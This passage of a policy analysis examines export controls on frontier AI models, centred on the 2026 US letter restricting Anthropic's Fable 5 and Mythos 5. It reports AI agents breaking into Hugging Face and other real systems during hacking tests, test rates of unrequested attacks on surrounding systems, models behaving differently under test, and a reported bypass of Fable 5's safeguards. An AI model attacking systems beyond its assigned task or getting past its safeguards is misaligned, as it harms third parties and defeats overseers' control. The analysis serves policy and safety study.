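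*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains why the gap between the capability that tests find and the most a model can do may be growing. DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by writing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Better software around a model helps too. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first system of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. Once somebody has published such a design, anyone with access to a suitable model can copy it.

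A third source of improvement is that a government may combine a model with things the developer's testers lack, such as a stock of undisclosed software flaws or classified weapons data. Goemans and colleagues say it is very hard to estimate how much this would help. This is especially awkward for export controls because a hostile government is often the buyer they are meant to stop, so the developer's tests may be least informative about the worst case.

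They suggest that developers test what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than look for the most it could ever do. A regulation could specify, for instance, five experts, three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. Every developer would then face the same test, but the result would still be only the best that testers had obtained so far. A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, so even a careful test can give false reassurance.

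Officials could respond by controlling any model whose dangerous capabilities nobody can rule out, as OpenAI did internally in August. This would give developers a good reason to test thoroughly. But as models improve, dangerous capabilities become harder to rule out, so the rule would cover more and more models that later turned out to be harmless. Officials would also have to say how much testing is enough to rule a capability out, which brings back the original problem.

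Timing is another difficulty, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it. OpenAI decided how much computing power to use for Astra long before it knew that the model could defeat a hardened browser. By the time it found out, the weights existed, employees were using the model, and a thief could have stolen it. An export rule can at least delay a foreign sale until the results are in, but it would have to treat each substantially improved version as a new item.

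### Room for disagreement

Two panels of experts with the same test results might well disagree about whether a model gives "meaningful" help or can attack "many" systems, whereas engineers calculating a rocket's range probably would not disagree.

Anthropic had to make a fine distinction of this kind in June 2026. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a published report on the models' tests, the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Yet it judged that the model had not reached CB-2. Both statements can be true, because CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and a model might help greatly with known ones. But whether an exporter kept a large foreign market could depend on such a judgment, and outsiders would find it hard to check.

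At present the developer describes the harm, chooses most of the tests, judges the results and sells the model. Outsiders cannot always tell who within the company does this work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A government body could judge the results instead, and AISI already tests models' hacking ability on simulated company networks. Such a body would need early access to the models and enough experts to form its own view.

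OpenAI has since proposed thresholds for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each agreed level. OpenAI would base the levels on other evaluations and on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This would be more objective than a panel's opinion, but perplexity is essentially another way of expressing a model's loss, which is a poor guide to particular abilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the levels.

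### Export rules that delay the tests

In biology, export controls can get in the way of testing. Many of the best experts are not American, and showing them controlled information counts as a deemed export, even in an American office. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how this affects AI companies. Testers write questions about making dangerous pathogens and toxins, collect the model's answers, and report how easily they got past its safeguards. Each of these documents may contain controlled information, and each foreign colleague who reads one may need separate permission.

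The difficulty depends on which rules apply. Under the Commerce Department's rules, many biological exports to Australia Group countries need no licence, so a Canadian or a German can often take part in the tests. The State Department's arms export rules, which cover agents designed or modified for military use, are much stricter. Companies need permission to share information about these agents even with Canadian, British and Australian colleagues, who have exemptions in other fields. Getting permission for the first time can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their tests within weeks. A company then has to delay the release, use only American testers or risk breaking the law.

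American testers also worry about a law that forbids them to provide any service they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think this should not apply to someone who tests a model in good faith, but as of December 2025 the government had not said so. OpenAI had raised the wider problem with the White House that October, listing export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing".

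This problem looks easier to solve than those of elicitation and judgement. Both departments can already issue permits that last several years and cover named experts, so a company that plans ahead should face the delay only once. Bloomfield and colleagues also propose clear guidance, faster decisions and a narrow exemption for approved organisations that screen their staff and keep records. They add that export controls can encourage testing, because a developer may be liable if its model gives controlled information to foreign users. But until the government fixes the problem, other export rules will slow down the biological tests that an export rule based on capability would need.

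### Why capability is not the same as hazard

A capability test measures what a model can do, but the danger to other people also depends on the safeguards around the model, who can use it, how well its targets are defended, and what the model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm.

OpenAI's published results for Astra's hacking ability come from the version for approved security professionals, and the version for ordinary users has tighter restrictions. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker limited to the public version may therefore get less help from Astra than from its weaker predecessor. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting through within eight attempts, unless OpenAI's other defences detected them first.

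The right test for export controls depends on what the buyer receives. Someone who has the weights can train the refusals away, so officials should judge a transfer of weights by what the model can do without safeguards. A customer who uses the model over the internet gets only what the safeguards let through. A single capability threshold would treat the two cases alike.

The hazard also depends on defences. Astra found two new flaws, which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers. Once the maintainers have fixed them, an attacker with the same model can no longer use those flaws on updated machines. The hazard can therefore fall while the capability stays the same, or rise if the software's users are slow to install the fixes.

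A model's own conduct can matter even when nobody intends harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026, no outside customer had asked for the attack, and OpenAI had not released the model, according to The Free Press Journal. An export licence would have made no difference, because OpenAI had not sent the weights to anybody. Anthropic later found that its own models had also broken into real systems during evaluations. The tests that would support a capability threshold can therefore be dangerous, especially since testers have to switch off safeguards to measure a model's full capabilities.

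OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the intrusion. Afterwards it built a test designed to draw a model into attacking the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none, although Astra is much better at hacking. AISI found the reverse in simulations with OpenAI's cyber filters turned off. An early version of Astra carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A model's behavior evidently depends a lot on the situation, and neither result follows from how capable the model is.

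### Is it still the best threshold available?

Defenders of capability thresholds can accept all of this and reply that every proxy leaves something out. A dangerous-capability evaluation at least tests for the harmful ability itself. It could identify a small biological model that a compute threshold would miss and clear a very large model that only makes videos. It would also have detected the change from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, whatever its cause.

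Defenders of a tested-capability threshold are right that it is closely tied to the harm. This advantage is greatest when a model passes a realistic test, as Astra did with the browser, because officials then know that the danger is real and can act on it. The advantage is smaller in biology, where a realistic test takes months and may still be inconclusive. It largely disappears when a model fails, because the exporter cannot prove that a better-equipped buyer would also fail to elicit the capability.

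A legal threshold would also give developers a reason to test less thoroughly or report less honestly. OpenAI's announcement that Astra was Critical did not restrict the model's exports. If it had triggered a licence requirement, the company would have risked its foreign sales, while a competitor that had tested less could have kept selling. A workable rule would therefore have to require the tests and give the final decision to someone other than the seller.

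Officials could then publish the names of the models that had reached the threshold. An exporter would look up a model as a laboratory looks up a pathogen on the Australia Group's list, without measuring anything. But anthrax has been on that list for decades, whereas AISI's results for Mythos Preview were out of date within a month. Officials would have to keep testing new versions, and each model would stay off the list until they had finished testing it.

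## What happened when the United States put AI models under export control in 2026?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two AI models by naming them in a letter to Anthropic, without using any of these thresholds. It withdrew the restriction 18 days later.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, could use it.

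At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its central sentence, quoted in Bloomberg News' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying "the Mythos or Fable models to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. The requirement covered deemed exports, so Anthropic could not let its foreign employees in the United States use the models without a licence. It would last until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

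According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so that night it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which Axios saw and reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place for Mythos 5. Anthropic could now supply it without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the annex "at any time". Fable 5 still needed a licence. Anthropic described the recipients of Mythos 5 as American organisations that operate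 and defend critical infrastructure, in a statement reproduced in Constellation Research's *Anthropic says Mythos 5 gets approval for small set of select customers*.

The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. S&P Global (2026) later called this a partial reversal, but Digital Policy Alert's independent record of the change, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, lists the control as revoked. Even so, Anthropic said it would continue to coordinate with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more of its American and foreign partners.

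### What prompted the letter?

According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models. Bloomberg News, which saw the same letter, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be true if Lutnick described a danger but gave no evidence of it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details.

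Anthropic's explanation is that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and that their report had reached the government. The company says the researchers got the model to identify a few minor, known flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Mayer Brown, summarising press reports, describes a much more serious bypass that gave access to the model's unrestricted ability to find unknown flaws and write working exploits.

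The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. According to Axios, the administration says that Amazon raised its concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and received its approval.

Hoefer also mentions a security researcher who saw the work behind the report and said it was ordinary defensive research, not a bypass. According to another report Hoefer mentions, which relied on a single source, officials worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic says officials never raised this. Hoefer adds that almost everything publicly known about the case came second-hand, much of it from people with an interest in how others understood it.

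Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, answered questions about the letter at a House hearing in July. He would not confirm a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had contacted the White House. According to S&P Global, he said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

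This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has summarised their view fairly, the testers' opinion of the safeguards is very unlikely to have been the reason for the letter.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. This political dispute gives critics reason to suspect the government's motives, but it is not evidence that the security concern was false.

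### Two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One of them, Section 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows the Commerce Department to impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations is a catch-all control. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security send an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

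Both grounds have weaknesses. Section 4817 concerns the technology itself. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the Act requires before the department identifies a technology for control. Rep. Liccardo's office published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

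Section 744.22 concerns the recipient. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for fearing that foreign intelligence services would want them, but it knows of no precedent for using the section to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or end use. The department could argue that a Chinese agency might use an account opened in Canada, but the same argument would justify a worldwide control on almost any useful product, and the regulation's focus on particular countries would have little effect.

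### A model as an item, and access as an export

The department may also have broken with its past practice in June by controlling a model itself, which Mayer Brown says would be a first. Entry 4E091 had covered only model weights. The difference matters because the Fable 5 that customers use consists of weights, filters and an online service, and Anthropic can change the filters without changing the weights. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, in which the department wanted to address the models' offensive output and was not claiming authority over AI models in general.

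The department also treated remote access as an export for the first time, contrary to the bureau's own advisory opinions. Mayer Brown sees the pending Remote Access Security Act as further evidence against the department, since Congress would presumably not need to grant a power that the department already had. That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to settle a doubtful point.

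If the department's reading is right and applies generally, many more companies could need licences. Mayer Brown gives the example of a cloud product that uses AI to find flaws in a customer's software, which an attacker could also use. A company could also need licences for the foreign engineers who maintain its AI systems.

### The lawsuit and the hearing

Anthropic complied with the letter and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, filed a complaint in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking the judge to vacate the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, that the model was integral to its platform, and that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

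*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims after the department withdrew the controls. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether a model is a controlled item or whether remote access is an export, and the department can still make the same argument again.

At the July hearing Kessler said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve is-informed letters. All three could therefore have had a say on whether a Canadian customer might use Fable 5 without ever having agreed that the customer needed a licence. Kessler's answer explains the bureau's usual procedure for such letters, but it does not obviously address the House members'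 question about section 4817.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had calculated that the bureau had added nobody to its public export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. That figure lends Meeks some support, though it is not a judgement on the Anthropic case.

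Another member asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the procedure in Executive Order 14409. That procedure is voluntary, but a developer that does not follow it now has to consider that it may get a letter like Anthropic's.

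### What did the control attach to?

The control applied to specific products by name. The published quotations from the letter contain no technical parameters, test scores or descriptions of forbidden capabilities, and the House members had to ask Lutnick what criteria he had used.

This was simpler for Anthropic than any control list because the company did not have to measure anything or interpret a phrase such as "specially designed". But it was useless to every other developer, because a company with a similar model could not tell whether it would be restricted next.

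Names are also a poor way to describe AI models, which change often. The sentence Bloomberg News quotes has no version numbers, so it could be read to include the older Mythos Preview or a later Fable. Anthropic took it to mean only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lutnick was dealing with one well-known company, so he could have cleared up any doubt in another letter. A general rule for hundreds of exporters would need a better description than a name, especially since a developer can retrain a model and rename it.

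Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, because the government had approved the organisations that would use it. Fable 5 returned four days later. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the underlying model changed between 9 June and 1 July. The licence requirement for Mythos 5 evidently depended on who the users were, and the one for Fable 5 seems to have depended on its safeguards.

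Before the withdrawal, Anthropic trained an improved filter to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the filter stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming than the previous one did.

Only Anthropic has given this account. In the same two weeks that the filter changed, Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases". He said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), which could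 refer to the filter or to the closer cooperation. Other developers therefore can't tell from his explanation which of the two would help them avoid a similar letter.

Safeguards would be an awkward criterion for a control list, because a developer can improve a filter overnight and someone else can find a way around it the next day. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to bypasses. A rule that required a licence for every model with a known bypass would therefore cover nearly all of them, and the company warned that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The department never published a standard, so it is unclear whether it was applying this one.

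### Any sensitive capability, or only a new one?

Hoefer sets out two theories of when a government should control a model. The capability-based theory is that officials should control any model that can do something sensitive, such as finding exploitable flaws, even if other models can do it too. The incremental-risk theory is that they should control a model only if it materially adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere.

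The case for looking at incremental risk is that controlling a widely available ability significantly harms American companies and their allies while denying a determined adversary very little. This approach would also keep controls rare. The case for controlling any sensitive capability is that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that the ability is new may act too late. Controlling any sensitive capability is also much easier to administer, because officials do not need to know what every other model can do. Hoefer suspects that agencies will favor it for this convenience, whether or not it is right. The drawback is that nearly every leading model can do something that an official could call sensitive.

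Anthropic argued that its models posed little incremental risk. It says that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the flaws described in Amazon's report. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company's position in an open letter. The House members asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to these models.

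But the result depends on what officials compare. Anthropic compared what the bypass had produced. It also says that Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. An adversary who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore gain a new capability. The table assumes Anthropic's claims are correct and counts the exploit demonstration as a sensitive capability.

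| What officials assess | Control any sensitive capability | Control only incremental risk |
|---|---|---|
| Output that the reported bypass got from Fable 5 | Licence | No licence |
| The underlying model without safeguards | Licence | Licence |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Licence | No licence |

Under the incremental-risk theory, officials therefore have to judge whether a small bypass might lead to a large one. Anthropic says that the reported technique exposed none of Mythos's special abilities, and that nobody had found a bypass that worked across a wide range of harmful tasks. But failed attempts at elicitation show only what testers have managed so far. That uncertainty could justify a short pause while the government investigated, but it is a weaker justification for a worldwide restriction with no end date.

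Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses. It would score how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion is essentially Hoefer's incremental-risk theory, and Amazon's finding would presumably score low on it. Officials could at least cite an agreed scale in a letter, although all the companies drafting it sell access to AI models.

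Hoefer thinks the government already has much of what it needs, since CAISI tests leading models before release, but lacks a published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions.

### GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners. According to Hiru News, the company delayed the full launch at the government's request and shared the partners' details with the authorities. In an announcement quoted by Mayer Brown, OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards wider release in the coming weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. Axios reports that OpenAI did not consider such government reviews sustainable.

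Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, a Lawfare article, that the administration extended its restrictions on Anthropic to GPT-5.6. This seems legally overstated, because OpenAI described a request, not a licence requirement. But the practical effect was much the same, since on 26 June both GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 were available to a short list of organisations known to the government. OpenAI had also just seen the administration restrict a competitor, which must have made the request harder to refuse.

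### Allies and open-weight rivals

Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that a model with strong hacking abilities could give a hostile actor real advantages if its safeguards failed. But they think that withholding models will not keep the United States ahead, and that the June control showed foreign customers they could suddenly lose access to American AI. They add that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American developers are foreign-born, so a ban on use by foreign nationals can lock many engineers out of their own company's model.

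Some of Graylin and Rosenwasser's evidence is weaker than it looks. The Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after Lutnick's letter and advertised its borderless access. Z.ai may well have chosen its advertising in response, but it cannot have developed the model in a day. They also cite the growth of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models. The Chinese models' share rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, so it does not measure the letter's effect.

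*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, agrees that allies now have a stronger reason to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones. It objects mainly to the procedure. RUSI sees good arguments for giving some users more access than others, but wants published criteria and some recourse for those who are refused. Unlike the American approach, it says, the EU AI Act gives officials a published statutory basis for demanding access to a model. RUSI warns that without a shared standard, each developer has to negotiate with the government alone, and a company already on a blacklist has little power to refuse.

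RUSI also thinks that focusing on the newest closed models is too narrow, because an attacker's skill and the software around a model matter a great deal. Anthropic reported that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group combined its own software with a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

### After June

In a 4 August letter published by Sen. Warner's office (2026), a group of senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a "clear public framework" for access to advanced models. The Commerce Department's November rule deals with remote access to chips, not to models.

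The chip rule differs from the June letter in almost every respect. It has a numerical threshold, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. The licence requirement applies to chips that have been shipped or transferred, so officials don't have to argue that remote access is itself an export. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the rule, the bureau can still use a private letter to tell a company that particular items need a licence because they might end up in a restricted data centre.

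As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have announced another export control on a named AI model. But is-informed letters are private, and the public learned of the June letter because Anthropic had to explain why two of its products had stopped working.

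## Can several triggers together do what no single threshold does?

The letter to Anthropic took effect within hours but gave other developers no rule to follow. Proposals for a lasting rule try to avoid the weaknesses of single thresholds in four ways. Officials could use training compute to choose which models to test, regulate large developers whatever they build, put a newly discovered hazard on a temporary list, or control who receives a model and on what terms.

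A rule with two triggers can apply when both are met or when either one is. Suppose a compute threshold and a test each catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger alone | 80% | 10% |
| Both must fire | 64% | 1% |
| Either is enough | 96% | 19% |

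Requiring a model to meet both triggers saves officials a lot of work but misses more than a third of the dangerous models. Accepting either trigger catches nearly all of them, along with almost a fifth of the harmless ones. These figures are invented to illustrate a real trade-off.

### Compute first, then tests

Under a layered rule, a developer that plans a training run above a compute threshold must test the finished model. Depending on the results, the developer may face no further duties, have to strengthen safeguards, or need a licence to export the weights. A regulator can revise both the compute threshold and the level of ability that triggers further duties. Heim and Koessler describe essentially this arrangement in their defence of compute thresholds, and De Mooy's public screen is a version with classified tests.

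Compulsory testing also reduces developers' incentive not to look for dangers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) treats that incentive as a drawback of capability thresholds. A developer above the compute threshold has to test for dangers, although it may not test thoroughly.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate the most advanced models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Khan (2026) went through the proposal line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

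OpenAI also left important terms undefined, including "severe risk" and the threshold at which a developer is covered. Such definitions can take years to settle. Khan's example is a law on reporting cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022, which four years later still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

Khan neither endorses nor rejects the layered design. Her main concern is that the tests, definitions and assessors should exist before Congress overrides state laws already in force. She also suggests that, with only about five leading developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than the new private auditing industry OpenAI has in mind.

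Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. An export rule would need to give officials a similar power to refuse licences, since otherwise exporters would only be notifying them.

The most serious weakness of a layered rule is that it applies only when both triggers are met, so it misses every dangerous model below the compute threshold. The regulator also has to define training compute, which is getting harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate synthetic training data, or training runs that fail and are restarted. They also imagine a model above the threshold discovering a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold.

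Revising the thresholds also takes time. Khan notes that American agencies normally have to invite comments on changes to binding rules and give reasons for them. If that took a year, and the length of tasks models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would be eight times as long when the revision took effect. Export officials can move faster because the Export Control Reform Act exempts them from advance notice and comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) cites this exemption. But Khan sees open consultation as a safeguard against regulators becoming too close to the companies they regulate, and a faster procedure would give up that safeguard.

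### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would put duties on large developers instead of particular models. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, $1 billion would pay for about seven training runs of 10^26 operations. They count only five to ten American companies at the frontier.

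They compare AI developers to banks. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product dangerous. The comparison works well for a model on the developer's own servers, where the company can change the model, the safeguards and the customers at any time. It works less well for exported weights, which are more like drugs in that the seller can't change what the file can do once a foreign buyer has it.

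A company-based rule still has practical advantages. The developer knows before training starts that the rule applies, and officials do not have to decide whether an altered model counts as a new one. The rule can also cover dangers that no test of a model would reveal. For example, a foreign rival might steal an unpublished training method from a developer with poor security and use it to build powerful models.

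California's SB 53 combines a model threshold with a company threshold. Some of its duties apply to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier ones apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Illinois's SB 315 also has a revenue test. Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts, but it is probably a worse guide to danger than spending, because a well-funded laboratory could train a very capable model before it had any revenue.

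A developer might try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to treat related companies as one, and that there are so few companies involved that evasion by any of them would be obvious.

They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller developers. If that happens, they say, company-based rules would still be necessary but might not be adequate. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" to the question of how to regulate the many developers behind the frontier. Goemans and colleagues add that such rules work poorly for open-weight models, where responsibility is spread among many people, and that strict entry requirements may favour established companies.

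A spending test also leaves a gap in export control, because it identifies the exporter but not the item. If officials required a licence for everything a covered company sent abroad, they would control its small, harmless models too. To be more selective, they would still need a threshold for models.

### A temporary place on the list

American officials can also control a new hazard before they have written a permanent list entry for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012) created a temporary category, 0Y521, for this purpose. The Y stands for a letter from A to E that shows the type of item, such as D for software or E for technology.

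The Commerce Department adds an item with the agreement of the State and Defense Departments. They must find that it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify control. The decision does not depend on the item's technical characteristics, and an entry may identify the item simply by its model number. Exporters then need a licence for every country except Canada, and officials decide applications case by case.

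The control lapses after a year unless the bureau moves the item to a permanent entry or extends the control. The bureau can extend it twice, for a year each time, if the government has proposed an international control to one of the supplier regimes. After three years, the head of the bureau can extend it again by determining that this is in the interest of national security or foreign policy.

The bureau has rarely used the category. In November 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) added an epoxy system that hides sensitive components from X-ray imaging, and removed software and technology for folding aircraft wings.

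The closest precedent for an AI model is the entry of January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images. To be covered, the software needed four features:

- a graphical interface for picking out examples of an object
- a step that evens out differences in scale, colour and rotation
- training on those examples
- recognition of objects by matching their rotational patterns

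This describes a narrow tool very precisely. A competing program that did the same job by a different method would have escaped control.

The United States proposed the same control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that the pandemic left members too little time to discuss it. The bureau extended the entry twice, until January 2023. The bureau's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still showed that end date in June 2026, so the control has presumably lapsed. No general-purpose model was on the list.

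Using 0Y521 for AI models, as Mayer Brown suggests, would show all developers what worries the government. But the firm's version depends on first finding suitable technical parameters, which is the original problem. The category's own rules are less demanding, so the bureau could apparently have listed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by name in June 2026. Unlike the letter to Anthropic, such an entry would have been public, required the agreement of three departments, and had an end date.

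Critics object that officials can impose the control before justifying it. The law firm Arent Fox complains in *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs for Emerging Technologies*, its commentary on the 2012 rule, that companies get no advance notice and no formal right of appeal. The only industry advice before an item is listed seems to come from the bureau's technical advisory committees.

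These complaints are more serious for AI than for epoxy. Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4 with Opus 4.6 in less than a year, so even a one-year control could last for most of a model's commercial life. An entry naming the old model might also not cover its more capable successor. And because published software is generally outside the export rules, the category cannot cover open weights.

### Controlling release and use

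Officials can also control how a model reaches people without defining what makes it dangerous. They might allow access in stages, require checks on customers, or restrict the publication of weights. The government used staged access in June 2026, when it let organisations on an approved list access Mythos 5 before lifting the other restrictions.

The Federation of American Scientists supports this approach for the trusted partners that receive new models early under Executive Order 14409. It notes that the order has no public criteria for choosing them, and wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, after consulting the heads of the NSA and CISA. RUSI's proposal for published criteria and some recourse for rejected applicants supports the same design. The Federation's plan for independent centres to assess the government's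 tests also fits a layered rule, although cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

Companies that rent out computing power could also check their customers. Goemans and colleagues discuss confirming customers' identities, scanning selected activity for signs of misuse, and looking for unusual patterns of computing. Critics have called identity checks incompatible with privacy rules. Scanning is limited because a cloud provider often cannot see what customers do on rented hardware, and a search for software flaws may not use enough computing to look unusual. Goemans and colleagues think the methods would work best together. For example, a suspicious request combined with a sudden rise in computing might justify inspecting a customer's records, unless the customer was a verified user with a legitimate reason.

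Publication is the decisive moment for an open-weight model. A developer could first offer the model through its own servers for several months, and publish the weights only if nobody found a serious danger. The delay would give testers more time and let software maintainers repair flaws the model had found.

In the United States, a law requiring such a delay would face obstacles from the exemption for published software and possibly from free speech protections. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley*, a case about encryption exports, that the First Amendment protects source code. It is unclear whether the same reasoning applies to model weights, which are numbers that nobody wrote and that people cannot read as they read code.

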